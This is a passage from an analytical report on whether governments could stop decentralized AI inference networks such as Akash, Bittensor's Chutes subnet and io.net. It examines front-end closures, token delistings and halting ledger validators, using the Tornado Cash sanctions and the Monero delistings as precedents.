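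This is io.net's own account, and the company had reason to blame attackers for its inflated numbers. It published the post-mortem after critics, most prominently the former pharmaceutical executive Martin Shkreli, publicly questioned its GPU counts. But the account is hardly flattering, since the company concedes in it that its first round of verification failed.

The fakes affected real supply as well as the statistics. The Block reports that io.net spent several days trying to separate them from real machines, and that Shadid warned of a temporary shortage while genuine suppliers reconnected. Cryptonews' *Io.net CEO Details Recent Sybil Attack and New Security Measures* describes how the company then changed its dashboard to show connected and verified devices separately. Later that year, under a new chief executive, the company planned memory checks, deposits that cheats could lose, and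 identity checks for enterprise suppliers. The current hourly test includes the memory check, making it harder to pass off a cheap GPU as an expensive one.

Even honest newcomers can only bring GPUs that they own or can rent. The stock of GPUs at Chutes shrank despite Bittensor's open registration. When GPUs are scarce everywhere, new operators have to outbid other buyers for them.

Newcomers also need a working registration system. Bittensor miners register and publish their internet addresses through Bittensor's ledger, and Akash providers register through Akash's. If a network's ledger stopped, new machines could not replace those that left. In the model, *e* would fall to zero, and with ordinary exits of 2% a day, the network would lose half its nodes in about five weeks. On io.net, newcomers depend on the company's servers instead of a ledger.

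New miners also need a reason to join, and a rush to replace lost miners can discourage them by raising the fee. Targon's miners share about 8.4 TAO per cycle, which would average 0.044 TAO each among 192 miners. At that rate, a newcomer would take almost four months to earn back the maximum fee of 100 TAO, before paying for electricity or hardware. Most would presumably wait for the fee to fall, which slows replacement when the subnet needs it most. A fall in the token's price would also discourage them.

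Keeping out operators who misreport their hardware is difficult because they control the machine that does the reporting. AEP-86 lists several ways an Akash provider could cheat, such as feeding false system files to the inspection software or running it inside a virtual machine that imitates better hardware. It treats performance as the final test, since a provider that claims eight high-end GPUs has to match their speed.

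Somebody has to run such tests and decide what happens to machines that fail, and a court or government could pressure whoever does. On io.net that is the company, and on Akash it would be the auditors, to the extent that customers rely on their ratings. Bittensor's registration fee makes fakes more expensive without anyone having to approve applicants. But paying the fee doesn't prove that a miner has a real GPU, so Bittensor relies on its scoring validators to judge that.

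## Websites, APIs and control platforms run by one company

However many machines join a network, customers need a way to reach them, and most rely on a service that one company runs. People use "front end" for three kinds of service, and closing them has different effects:

- A replaceable website shows customers what is on the ledger and helps them add to it. Customers hold the keys to their own crypto wallets, so anyone can build another site that does the same job.
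- A hosted API keeps customers' accounts and balances on a company's servers and passes their requests to machines. Someone who copied the website would have none of those accounts.
- A control platform decides which machine does which job. Without it, customers and machines have no way to find each other.

### Who runs what

Akash's web console used to serve both customers with their own wallets and customers who paid by card. Akash Network's *Console Split*, a plan from April 2026, divides it into two applications. One of them, Console Air, is for customers who sign transactions and pay from their own wallets. It is open source, so it is close to a purely replaceable website, although it shares some of the main Console's servers for data such as prices.

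The main Console now accepts only cards, coupons and trial credits. Akash Network's *How funding works* explains that customers buy credits in dollars, and that Console converts them to the network's payment token and keeps the customers' deployments funded. This gives the team that runs Console power over running jobs. In the hypothetical case of the closed website, leases ran to their end and a few customers renewed directly. A card customer of Console can't renew directly, because Console manages the wallet that pays for the lease. If the team stopped adding money, the job would stop when its deposit ran out. The team could presumably also end the lease immediately.

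AkashML is a hosted API, so users' requests pass through it to reach the GPUs. Closing it would stop those requests within minutes, even if every GPU stayed on.

Chutes, the Bittensor subnet, works much the same way. Chutes' *Terms of Service* (2026) name the operator as Chutes Global Corp., a Delaware corporation. The company issues the API keys, bills customers, routes their requests and can discontinue the service with reasonable notice. Chutes offers end-to-end encryption for models that run in protected hardware, but the encrypted text still passes through the company's servers, so the company can refuse to forward it.

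The terms also show that Chutes may not always use Bittensor miners. If a model is outside the protected hardware, an outside inference company may run it on its own machines, possibly in Asia. That company can have a model withdrawn with little or no notice. Chutes doesn't say how many requests go to such companies, so its traffic is an uncertain measure of how much inference Bittensor's miners do.

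io.net runs a control platform. Own Your Mind describes the software that assigns its jobs as closed-source and operated by a single entity, and says the same of Aethir, another GPU network. Aethir has since added a hosted API as well. Own Your Mind's *Compute providers are climbing the stack* (2026) reports that Aethir Mesh, launched on 3 June, sells access to open-weight models running on Aethir's own network. The newsletter compares its convenience to that of an OpenAI endpoint and says it does nothing to solve the problem of control.

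| Service | What closing it does to running jobs | What a replacement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Console Air | Nothing directly | A copy of the site |
| Akash Console (cards) | They stop when funding runs out, or sooner | New accounts, or customers with their own wallets |
| AkashML | Requests stop at once | Another API with GPUs behind it |
| Chutes | Requests stop at once | A new API, new accounts and willing miners |
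| io.net | They probably stop | A new matching platform, and suppliers who install its software |

### Ledger access points and card payments

Software usually reads a ledger, or adds a record to it, through an RPC endpoint, a server that keeps a copy of the ledger. OnFinality's *Bittensor RPC* lists three public endpoints for Bittensor's main network, run by Opentensor (the foundation that develops Bittensor), Blockmachine and OnFinality. All three limit how many requests a user can send. If they closed, miners and scoring validators who relied on them would be unable to read the ledger until they found another endpoint or ran their own copy.

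Losing an access point to the ledger would probably be little more than a nuisance to people who already manage servers. Chutes customers wouldn't notice directly, because they never connect to the ledger. Access points matter more for customers who use their own wallets, since many people keep their wallet's default endpoint.

Card payments are a stronger lever on Akash. More than 85% of spending on Console came from card users, according to the Console Split plan, and the card-only Console does not accept wallet payments. A card processor that dropped Console would do nearly as much damage as a court order closing the site. Chutes accepts cards through Stripe, but it also takes TAO and other crypto deposits, so it could still serve customers willing to pay in crypto if it lost Stripe. io.net added Stripe in June 2026, along with x402, a payment method that lets AI agents rent GPUs without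 a person involved.

### Would closing them stop most use?

The case for targeting front ends is that most customers use a few company-run services, so a government could stop most use of the network by ordering those companies to close them.

Usage figures only partly support the premise about customers. Everyone who uses Chutes' API or io.net's platform depends on the company behind it. For Akash, card users' 85% share covers only spending on Console and leaves out customers who use the command line. If Console handled half of all Akash spending, card users would account for about 43% of the total. Akash hasn't published Console's share of total spending.

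Chutes also does not handle all of Bittensor's inference. Learn Bittensor's *Chutes* put the subnet's share of all Bittensor emissions at 14.77%, and The TAO Daily reported in March 2026 that the share had dropped to levels last seen in February 2025. Emissions follow token prices more than usage, so these figures are weak evidence of how many requests the other subnets serve.

Chutes is the clearest example of a company that a government can order to close, because it has a legal address in Wilmington, Delaware. Its terms already bar customers in places under comprehensive US sanctions, including Iran and North Korea, and to enforce this it screens accounts and payments and may use IP addresses. Those checks wouldn't be enough for an order like Anthropic's in June, because an IP address doesn't show a user's nationality. A copy of Console Air would be harder to close, because the person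 hosting it might be anonymous or live in a country that ignores the order. Even if that copy were closed, someone else could host another.

Whether customers would then stop using the network depends on how easily they can reach it another way. Developers who use Chutes or AkashML can switch to another API quickly because both follow a widely used format. Often they need only change a web address, a key and a model name. But the obvious alternative is another company's API, which may run in an ordinary data center. In that case the network would lose the work, though customers would still get their answers.

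Customers who rent whole machines on Akash could stay by dealing with the ledger directly. But Akash Network's *Console API for Managed Wallet Users* calls the older software route "hard if not impossible" for people who don't use crypto, since it requires a wallet and some knowledge of the underlying blockchain toolkit. Most customers who pay by card would probably leave, at least at first.

### The Tornado Cash sanctions

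No government has tried this on a distributed inference network. The best-measured precedent is the US action against Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that hides where cryptocurrency came from and runs mainly on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 1 ether, into a shared pool and receives a secret code for later withdrawing the same sum to a new address. Observers can't tell which depositor is withdrawing, and each deposit is better hidden when the pool contains more of them.

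The pools are programs stored on the ledger. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change them, so nobody could alter or remove them (Judge Willett, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, 2024). The website was separate and much easier to close.

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. The listing covered its website and 37 programs, and banned Americans from transacting with them. Within days Tornado Cash's website, email and GitHub accounts were down, according to The Block's *Infura and Alchemy are now blocking access to Tornado Cash*. Infura and Alchemy, the two most popular access points to Ethereum, began blocking requests to the mixer. MetaMask, a widely used wallet, connects through Infura by default. Circle, which issues the dollar-linked token USDC, froze the USDC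 in the listed wallets.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, removed the code and the main developers' accounts, and Dutch police arrested one developer. Five weeks after the listing, the Treasury clarified that Americans could still copy, publish and teach the code, as the digital rights group EFF (2023) explains. They could also visit archived copies of the website, as long as they didn't use the mixer. GitHub then put the code back in read-only form.

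The Tornado Cash programs kept running throughout. The Defiant's *Degens Tweak Feds to Protest Tornado Cash Ban* reported at the time that people who knew how could still call them directly. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found no sign that Ethereum as a whole stopped processing Tornado Cash transactions. The share of blocks that included them generally rose.

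### How far use fell, and how much came back

Usage collapsed anyway. Bitquery's *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, which analyzes every deposit on Ethereum up to 12 August 2026, has the longest record. The 2022 figures here are daily averages calculated from its quarterly totals.

| Period | Deposits per day |
|---|---|
| April to June 2022 | 247 |
| October to December 2022 | 33 |
| July to December 2024 | 43 |
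| January to June 2025 | 77 |
| July to December 2025 | 159 |
| January to June 2026 | 162 |
| 1 July to 12 August 2026 | 358 |

Published estimates of the fall in Tornado Cash use range from 72% to 97%, mostly because they cover different periods. Brownworth and colleagues found that average weekly transactions were 72% lower after the sanctions, up to December 2023, than before them. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports a drop of more than 90% within a month on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. Bitquery found that deposits fell by nine-tenths within two months, after which activity settled at about a quarter of its previous level. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) reports a 97% fall in daily transactions on the original version of Tornado Cash. Together, these estimates suggest that use fell by about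 nine-tenths at first and by about three-quarters over the longer run.

The money in the pools recovered sooner than the number of transactions. By Bitquery's count, the balance fell from about 214,000 ether at the end of June 2022 to 88,000 three months later, then rose to 126,000 by mid-2023. Brownworth and colleagues also found the pools refilling. Cristodaro and colleagues instead describe persistent outflows, but some of the other figures in their paper look wrong. It gives an average of over 3,800 Ethereum deposits a week before the sanctions, which would imply more than half a million in total, yet its own table lists about 202,000 through June 2025.

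Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury over the sanctions and lost in August 2023. A federal appeals court reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. Willett's opinion held that the law lets the government block a foreign person's property, and that a program nobody can own or control is not property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, citing a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise (quoted in Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update*, 2025).

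Deposits rose 69% the next month, and the number of depositing wallets more than doubled. Cristodaro and colleagues saw no real rebound, but their data end in June 2025, when the daily rate was still far below its 2022 level. The later record is less impressive than it looks, because almost two-thirds of the deposits in July 2026 went into the smallest pool, which takes 0.1 ether at a time, and there are about a third fewer depositors than before the sanctions. A few people can also move the totals. On 23 July, someone who had exploited the crypto exchange Drift put through $44 million in under two hours, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026).

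During the sanctions, cautious users left Tornado Cash, some of them for Railgun, a rival that screens deposits for stolen money. Thieves had more reason to put up with the inconvenience. Before August 2022, about 14% of depositors had received their funds from a centralized exchange, which normally checks its customers' identities. Wu and Bear found that this share fell below 3%. They also cite a study in which attackers used Tornado Cash in 78% of Ethereum security incidents through mid-2025. If a government closed an AI front end to stop hackers, total use might similarly fall a lot, while use by hackers fell much less.

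### Where the comparison fails

The Tornado Cash case probably exaggerates what closing a front end would do to inference. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use Tornado Cash by any route, so the fall in use reflects the ban as well as the missing website, and no study separates the two. An order that only closed Akash Console would leave its customers free to rent the same machines another way. Unlike a language model, a mixer also works less well with fewer users, because there are fewer deposits to hide among, and that drives out still more people.

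In another respect, the case makes inference networks look more resilient than they are. Ethereum's computers kept the mixer available at almost no extra cost because they were already running for every other program on the ledger. The mixer could therefore sit nearly idle for 31 months and still be ready when customers returned. Keeping a GPU available costs its owner electricity and the income from renting it to someone else. If Akash's customers had spent 72% less in 2025, its providers would have shared about $0.9 million instead of $3.15 million, and many would have left long before 31 months were up. Emissions would let Bittensor's miners hold out longer, provided the token kept its value.

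The closest parallel to node operators is the relayers, who submit withdrawals for a fee so that a user's new address doesn't need to hold any money. Anyone could register as a relayer by locking up some of Tornado Cash's token. According to Bitquery, three of the largest relayers stopped within days of the sanctions, and seven of the ten largest never came back. The number of distinct relayers fell 37% between two periods of similar length, from 3,114 before the sanctions to 1,957 while they were in force. Open entry didn't prevent the decline, but enough relayers remained to handle the much smaller demand.

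The appeals court's ruling offers little protection to inference companies such as Chutes Global Corp., which controls its API. The ruling covers programs that nobody controls, and *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash*, by the law firm BCLP, notes that it may not help networks whose operators keep some control.

### What open node entry can do

Closing a front end makes customers scarce, and new machines don't bring them back. If demand on Akash fell by 72% from its 2025 level and no provider left, average utilization would drop from 60% to about 17%, and every new provider would lower it further. Permissionless entry for node operators is most useful when machines, rather than customers, are scarce.

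Who else may run a front end matters more. Akash's providers can bid on orders from any website, so a new site could use the same machines if it launched before their owners quit. Accepting card payments would be harder, because the new operator would need a payment processor and would become a company that a court could find.

Replacing Chutes would take longer. The company says parts of its platform are open source, but a successor couldn't simply take over the keys and balances of Chutes' customers. The successor would have to build a service that miners were willing to join. Open node entry would help, because a successor could register its own subnet and any miner who paid the fee could move there without Chutes' permission. io.net's suppliers are also free to leave, but they would need another platform, and someone would first have to write software to replace io.net's closed code.

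## Exchange listings and the price of the token

Closing a front end takes away a network's customers. Removing its token from exchanges would instead cut the pay of the people who run the machines. The argument for this lever runs through six steps:

1. Exchanges delist the token, meaning that they stop offering trade in it.
2. Holders find it harder to sell.
3. The price falls.
4. Operators' pay drops below their costs.
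5. Operators switch their machines off or use them for something else.
6. The network does less inference.

*SoK* (2022), an academic survey of blockchain decentralization, describes a similar sequence for blockchains in general. If only a few marketplaces list a token, smaller trades can move its price. If the price falls, mining becomes less profitable, which indirectly threatens the blockchain's ability to keep working.

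### Where the tokens trade

In a June 2026 snapshot from the crypto news site AMBCrypto, the exchange KuCoin's main trading pair accounted for 17.7% of TAO's daily volume, two pairs on Binance for 16.4% and one on Coinbase for 4.1%. Upbit, a large South Korean exchange, also lists TAO. The US government could give orders directly to Coinbase, an American company, but most of the trading happens elsewhere. Grayscale, a US fund manager, warns investors that regulators could classify TAO as a security, according to The TAO Daily's *Grayscale Files Amended S-1 for Bittensor Trust*. That classification would make it much harder for US exchanges to keep listing the token.

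Decentralized exchanges are harder to reach. These are programs on a ledger that let people swap tokens from a shared pool. TAO has traded on Solana's decentralized exchanges since 5 May 2026, according to Value the Markets' *Bittensor Elevates Its Profile by Launching TAO Token on Solana*. IO is a Solana token, so its holders can use them too. AKT trades on Osmosis, another decentralized exchange, as well as on Upbit. Subnets' alpha tokens trade in pools on Bittensor's own ledger, where no outside exchange can delist them. CoinGecko shows about $5.7 million in daily volume there.

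Investors can also hold TAO through funds. Shares in Grayscale's Bittensor trust trade on OTCQX, a US market outside the main stock exchanges. EconoTimes' *Grayscale Amends Bittensor Trust Filing for Planned NYSE Arca Listing* (2026) reports that Grayscale wants to list the trust on NYSE Arca, a larger exchange, but has no start date. BlockEden.xyz's *The First AI-Crypto ETF Race* (2026) describes a competing bid by the fund manager Bitwise. The Grayscale trust is small, with about 2.47 million shares in October, according to Equibles' *GTAO · Grayscale Bittensor Trust (TAO) · Short Volume*, each backed by $4.85 of assets. Its total of about $12 million is roughly the value of the TAO that Bittensor issues in 13 days at October's price of $250.

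Miners would probably still find buyers after a wave of delistings. At the default 41% share of emissions and a price of $250 per TAO, they earn about $370,000 a day. CoinGecko put TAO's trading volume at $126 million on a day in May 2026, more than 300 times as much. Even if 90% of that trading disappeared, miners selling everything they earned would account for only about 3% of the rest. Exchanges sometimes exaggerate their volumes, but the margin is wide.

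Selling alpha for TAO can be harder than selling TAO for dollars. Maymin found that the pools of the smallest third of subnets typically held about 540 TAO. A miner who sells alpha worth 5% of a pool's TAO gets roughly 5% less than the quoted price. Delisting TAO wouldn't change that discount, but it would lower the dollar value of the TAO the miner received.

So the main danger to miners is the price that buyers are willing to pay, which depends on investors more than on miners' sales.

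### What happened when exchanges dropped Monero

The network of the cryptocurrency Monero kept running after many exchanges stopped listing the token. Monero hides who pays whom and how much, and the exchanges dropped it because regulators want them to be able to trace payments.

In February 2024 Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, gave two weeks' notice that it would delist Monero. The price fell immediately, dropping below $120 for the first time since November 2022, according to Forkast's *Monero sinks as Binance announces delisting*. Renwick and Gleasure (2026), in *Are The Regulators Winning The Fight With Anonymity-Enhancing Coins?*, estimated what the price would have been without the delisting. They used the synthetic control method, which usually bases such an estimate on a weighted mix of similar assets. They found that the delisting significantly lowered Monero's price,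 with no immediate recovery.

*The Fortunes of Monero*, a blog post by the exchange Bitfinex, seems to contradict this. It reported about a month after the delisting that the price had almost returned to its earlier level. Both accounts can be right, because bitcoin hit a record high that same week, and Monero could have nearly regained its old price while still falling relative to the rest of the market. In the longer run, delisting did not keep the price down. In February 2026 an article on Binance quoted Monero at $335.66, nearly three times its level after the announcement.

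The damage to liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, lasted longer. DL News reported in *Monero and Zcash's liquidity dries up as Binance eyes delisting privacy coins* that liquidity was already shrinking before Binance acted. Trading then shifted to less regulated exchanges. Two of these, Poloniex and Yobit, increased their share of the volume in leading privacy coins from 18% in 2021 to nearly 40% later, according to data from the research firm Kaiko in Coinspeaker's *Monero (XMR), ZCash (ZEC) and Other Privacy Coins Face Highest Delisting*. Kopyciok, Victor and Schmid (2025), in *Monero's Decentralized P2P Exchanges*, link the recent popularity of exchanges with no central owner to the delistings. TRM Labs found in *Monero in 2025* that Monero's price was about two and a half times as volatile as bitcoin's over a 30-day period, and attributed this to thin, fragmented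 markets.

Analysts disagree about whether Monero use fell. TRM Labs, which sells blockchain-tracing services, found that transactions in 2024 and 2025 stayed well above 2020 and early 2021 levels. Eric Jardine of Chainalysis, a competitor, said activity on Western darknet markets fell sharply after OKX and Binance removed the coin, and ForkLog cites data showing that daily Monero transactions nearly halved in the year to March 2025. Bitfinex reported record daily transactions in March 2024, so ForkLog's comparison starts from a peak, while TRM's starts from the lower levels of 2020 and early 2021.

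Evidence from new listings is consistent with the price studies. Luo, Wang and Wei summarize research showing that token prices rise in the short term when Coinbase or Binance lists them, with larger gains on Coinbase. TAO rose about 21% after Upbit listed it, according to Coinbase. Exchanges may pick tokens that are already attracting buyers, so some of these gains might have happened without a listing.

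Delisting could hurt TAO more than it hurt Monero. Monero's remaining users put up with the inconvenience because they want the privacy the coin provides. Chutes' customers can buy inference with a card and never touch TAO, so the token's price depends more on investors, who care about being able to sell.

### When a miner stops

Suppose a miner rents a GPU for $2 an hour and earns 0.01 TAO an hour with it. At $250 per TAO, that is $2.50, leaving a profit of 50 cents. The profit disappears at $200 per TAO, after a fall of 20%. In general,

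break-even price = hourly cost of staying / TAO earned per hour.

The cost of staying is whatever the miner would save, or could earn elsewhere, by stopping. These invented cases show how far it can move the break-even point:

| Miner's situation | Cost of staying per hour | TAO per hour | Break-even price | Fall from $250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents the GPU | $2.00 | 0.01 | $200 | 20% |
| Rents it after GPU rents drop | $1.50 | 0.01 | $150 | 40% |
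| Owns it and could rent it out | $1.75 | 0.01 | $175 | 30% |
| Owns it, has no other use for it and pays only for power | $0.25 | 0.01 | $25 | 90% |
| Rents it, and half the subnet's other capacity has left | $2.00 | about 0.02 | about $100 | about 60% |

An owner's decision to keep a GPU on the network depends on whether someone else would pay to use it, not on its original price, because leaving won't bring that money back. GPUs can do many kinds of work, so when they are scarce, an owner has a good alternative and leaves sooner. The GPU may then run the same open-weight model for an ordinary cloud company, so total inference worldwide may not fall even though the network does less.

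A miner who receives $2.50 in dollars rather than tokens is not affected by the token's price, as long as the payer has the dollars. Among miners paid in tokens, a fall in the price hurts those who must sell every week to pay rent much more than those with savings, who can keep mining at a loss and wait for a recovery.

### Bittensor's halving and other pay cuts

Bittensor's miners have already had a large pay cut without any delisting. On 14 December 2025, the halving cut daily emissions from about 7,200 TAO to 3,600. If the token's price and the competing machines stay the same, this reduces miners' revenue as much as a 50% fall in the price would. The miner in the example would earn 0.005 TAO an hour instead of 0.01, and would need a price of $400 to break even.

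TAO's price also fell, from about $408 in June 2025 to $209 a year later, according to Coinbase. Together, the lower price and the halving cut the value of a day's emissions by 74%, from about $2.9 million to $750,000.

Bittensor kept operating through all of this, and in March 2026 it had about twice as many subnets as a year earlier. But a subnet can survive with far fewer GPUs, and there doesn't seem to be a published count of working miners before and after the halving.

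Chutes' stock of GPUs began falling in December, the month of the halving, and dropped by two-thirds. This is the closest thing to a test of the delisting argument, which implies that lower pay would drive miners away. But the GPU market also tightened during those months, and Chutes' share of Bittensor's emissions fell. Either change could have driven miners away without the halving.

The price of Akash's token, AKT, rose 41.6% in the first quarter of 2026 while the number of active providers and the network's revenue both fell, according to Pluang's *Akash links compute demand to AKT token value with new Burn-Mint model* (2026). MEXC's *AKT After the AI Rally* (2026) reports that revenue fell 45%, even though the number of leases grew 27.1%. One quarter is little evidence, but it makes sense that providers would care more about customers' spending than about the token's price, since that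 spending pays them.

Losing machines also doesn't reduce inference proportionally. Akash's reported utilization is 60%, so up to 40% of its GPUs could leave before the network ran short, if the remaining ones were the right type and in the right places.

### How Akash's payment system changes the risk

Akash's dollar-based payment system still needs a working market for AKT. Under this "burn-mint equilibrium", a payment goes through these steps:

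1. A customer wants $1,000 of computing. If AKT costs $1.14, the customer supplies about 877 AKT, or pays by card and Akash's Console buys the AKT.
2. The AKT goes into a vault, out of circulation. The customer receives 1,000 ACT, credits worth $1 each that nobody can trade.
3. The provider earns ACT as the lease runs.
4. The ledger destroys the ACT and gives the provider AKT worth the same number of dollars at that day's price.

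The provider receives $1,000 worth of AKT, valued at the price when it is paid. If AKT has fallen to $0.90 by then, the provider gets about 1,111 AKT. The first 877 come from the vault, and the software creates the other 234. If AKT has risen to $1.50, the provider gets only about 667, and the rest of the 877 stays in the vault.

A falling AKT price doesn't cut an Akash provider's pay the way a falling token price cuts a Bittensor miner's. Akash Network's *BME Testnet Overview* describes providers converting ACT, the stable credits, to AKT themselves, so they can hold the ACT until they are ready to sell. They still need a buyer for the AKT if they need dollars, and the price could move before they sell.

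The weak point is the supply of new credits. Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash* defines a collateral ratio:

collateral ratio = AKT in the vault × AKT price / ACT outstanding.

The system issues a warning when the vault holds less than $0.95 of AKT per credit. Below $0.90, it stops creating ACT but keeps paying providers. If the vault held exactly $1 of AKT per credit, a price fall of just over 10% would trigger the halt. With a reserve, or a surplus left by earlier price rises, the price could fall further before that happened.

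Running jobs would continue on credits that customers already held. Akash Network's worked example assumes the average customer keeps seven days' worth. As these ran out, jobs would stop unless customers found another way to pay. As a fallback, the design lets them pay in AKT directly, which should work better for people who already own AKT than for those who pay by card.

Paying providers during a halt would lower the ratio. Suppose $10 million of credits are outstanding and the vault's AKT is worth $8.8 million, a ratio of 0.88. After providers redeem $5 million, the vault has $3.8 million to cover the remaining $5 million, and the ratio is 0.76. Under the published design, minting would then resume only if the price recovered or someone added AKT to the vault.

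The system also depends on reliable prices. It combines a 30-minute average from Osmosis with a price from an outside service, and it rejects transactions if the prices are out of date or too far apart. If delistings left AKT trading in a few thin markets, large gaps between the two prices would become more likely, and they could block payments to providers as well as new credits.

*What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash* (Javed, 2026) reports that the halt worked as intended in a two-week test before launch. Testers found one bug, which stopped minting when the system should only have issued a warning, and the developers fixed it.

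Akash was less exposed to the delisting of its token, AKT, when customers could pay in USDC, a dollar-linked token. Javed explains that the network dropped this option because it weakened demand for AKT. USDC's issuer also has leverage because it can freeze the token, as it did with USDC at addresses linked to Tornado Cash.

### Suspending deposits is different from delisting

Exchanges often stop accepting transfers of a token for a few hours while its ledger is upgraded. BitcoinWorld's *Upbit Announces Critical AKT Suspension for Major Akash Network Upgrade* (2025) describes one such pause, during which Upbit's customers could still trade the AKT they already had on the exchange. The article gives an estimated duration of two to eight hours.

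A suspension of deposits can affect an operator sooner than a delisting. An operator who has just earned AKT can't send it to the exchange to sell, even though the exchange still shows a price and other people are trading. A delisting ends trading for everyone on that exchange, but usually after notice, which gives operators time to sell or find another market.

A government could order exchanges to block deposits from a network indefinitely. This would hurt operators who sell their tokens every day, but only once they ran short of cash. They could get around the block by using an exchange in another country or, for TAO and IO, by swapping their tokens on Solana.

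### Too slow for an emergency

The price of a token can collapse within hours of an announcement, but miners withdraw their machines more slowly. A miner who rents by the hour can quit the same day, but one with a monthly contract has already paid and may as well continue until it ends. For an owner with cheap power, the price may never fall far enough to make mining unprofitable. Many miners would also wait to see whether the price recovered. TAO lost about a third of its value in the month to early June 2026, then jumped after the order against Anthropic, so a miner who quit at the first sharp fall would have missed the rebound.

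Delisting is a poor choice if a government needs to stop a model within hours. A fall in the token's price could trigger Akash's halt on new credits the same day, but even that leaves existing jobs running. Delisting is better suited to a campaign lasting months, and it works best when many countries take part, as they did against Monero.

### Why open entry helps little

Permissionless entry replaces machines that police have seized, but it can't make an unprofitable job profitable. Suppose a Bittensor subnet pays its miners a total of *E* TAO an hour, the price is *P* dollars and each GPU costs *c* dollars an hour. If anyone can join, newcomers will keep arriving until the profit is gone, which happens when the number of GPUs is

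N = E × P / c.

Take a subnet that pays 10 TAO an hour to GPUs that cost $2 an hour each:

| Price of TAO | GPUs the subnet can support |
|---|---|
| $250 | 1,250 |
| $200 | 1,000 |
| $125 | 625 |
| $25 | 125 |

At a token price of $250, 1,000 GPUs each earn the 50-cent profit from the earlier example. That profit attracts another 250 GPUs, after which none earns a profit and any fall in price would cause a loss. Open entry therefore gives the subnet more machines when the price is high, but it also removes the margin that would have kept them there when the price fell. Real miners' costs vary, and those with the cheapest power would stay longest.

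The table also shows why a lower price shrinks a network without necessarily closing it. Halving the price halves the number of GPUs, and even a 90% fall leaves 125. Bittensor's registration fee would soften the decline further, because it is in TAO and so gets cheaper in dollars as the price falls. Some people may also join at a loss because they expect the token to recover.

Customers' money can also replace emissions. If all of Chutes' July revenue of about $380,000 had gone to miners, it would have been enough to rent about 250 GPUs around the clock at $2 an hour. A service that paid its miners this way could keep running even if its token were worthless, but only at the size its customers would pay for.

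## Validators that keep the ledger

Stopping the ledger would freeze every registration, score, lease and payment at once, whereas a falling token price drives machines away over weeks or months. Only a handful of ledger validators may be needed to stop it. But machines that are already answering requests rarely need the ledger, so most inference could continue even if a government stopped it.

### How many validators have to stop

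One validator proposes a new block, and then the validators vote to make it final, after which nobody can reverse it under the ledger's rules. Akash and Bittensor connect proposal and finalization differently, so their ledgers fail differently.

Akash's ledger uses Tendermint, a protocol in which each block must be final before work on the next one starts. Akash Network puts the time between blocks at about five seconds. In that time, one validator proposes a block and the others vote on it in two rounds. Each round needs more than two-thirds of the voting power, and a validator's power depends on how much AKT its owner and supporters have staked. If validators with a third of the power stop voting, the rest hold exactly two-thirds, which is not enough, so no more blocks appear until some of the missing validators return.

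Bittensor uses one program, Aura, to give approved validators turns at making blocks, and another, GRANDPA, to count the votes on finality. If a third of the voting weight goes missing, finality stops, but the remaining validators can keep making blocks. The missing validators' turns would pass without a block. If all validators had equal weight and an equal share of turns, the average gap between blocks would grow from 12 seconds to 18, and a 72-minute pay cycle would last 108 minutes. Miners would still earn tokens, but in blocks that validators might later discard. Miners might also struggle to sell the tokens, because exchanges usually wait for finality before crediting a deposit. An attacker could stop block production only by silencing every approved validator or cutting all of them off from the rest of the network.

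The Nakamoto coefficient, named after Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, is the smallest number of parties who could stop a ledger by acting together. To find it for a ledger like Akash's, rank the validators by voting power and add up their shares from the top until the total reaches one-third. Here is an invented list of 100 validators:

| Validator | Share of voting power | Running total |
|---|---|---|
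| A | 9% | 9% |
| B | 7% | 16% |
| C | 6% | 22% |
| D | 5% | 27% |
| E | 4% | 31% |
| F | 3% | 34% |
| The other 94 | 66% | 100% |

The coefficient is six. If one company runs A, C and E, the coefficient falls to four, because that company, B, D and F together have 34%. If all six rent their servers from the same cloud provider, that provider could stop the ledger by itself.

Akash has about 100 validators, so its coefficient could be at most 34, and only if they all had equal stakes. Stakes are rarely equal, so the true number is probably much lower.

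A government may need to compel many more validators than the coefficient implies. If the company that runs A, C and E is in a country that ignores US court orders, a US court would have to reach B, D and F, plus 27 of the other 94 validators if those are all the same size. Some of these 30 validators may also be abroad.

They would also have to stop at about the same time. Akash's ledger drops a validator from the active group if it signs fewer than 5% of the last 30,000 blocks, a period of about 41 hours. If two groups of validators, each with 20% of the voting power, went offline together on Monday, the ledger would stop. If only one group left on Monday, the other validators would carry on, and the ledger would drop the missing ones by Wednesday. The second group could then leave without stopping the ledger, because it would have only a quarter of the remaining power.

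Once the ledger has stopped, this repair no longer works, because it depends on counting missed blocks and there are no new blocks to miss. New validators can't replace the missing ones either, because registering requires a transaction, which the stopped ledger can't process. The remaining validators would have to agree to restart from a saved copy with a different list of members, which is a fork. Exchanges, providers and customers would then have to accept the restarted ledger as the real one.

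### Buying a third

Someone with enough money could stop Akash's ledger without compelling anyone. According to Daodu, 97.3% of the vote, about 60 million AKT, favored moving to Solana, on a turnout of 69.4%. If that turnout is a share of staked AKT, as is usual on ledgers built with the same software, holders had staked roughly 89 million AKT. A newcomer who staked half that, about 44 million, would have a third of the new total. At the early November price of $0.61, that would cost $27 million, though buying so many tokens would push up the price.

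The newcomer could then switch off its validators. Akash takes 5% of a validator's stake for signing two conflicting blocks, but nothing for going offline. The newcomer's main loss would come from the fall in AKT's price, which a government might not mind.

Open entry makes this ledger easier to stop, because a hostile buyer can become a validator under the same rule as honest people. Bittensor's approved list would keep that buyer out, but it has the opposite weakness, which became clear in 2024.

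### The Bittensor halt of July 2024

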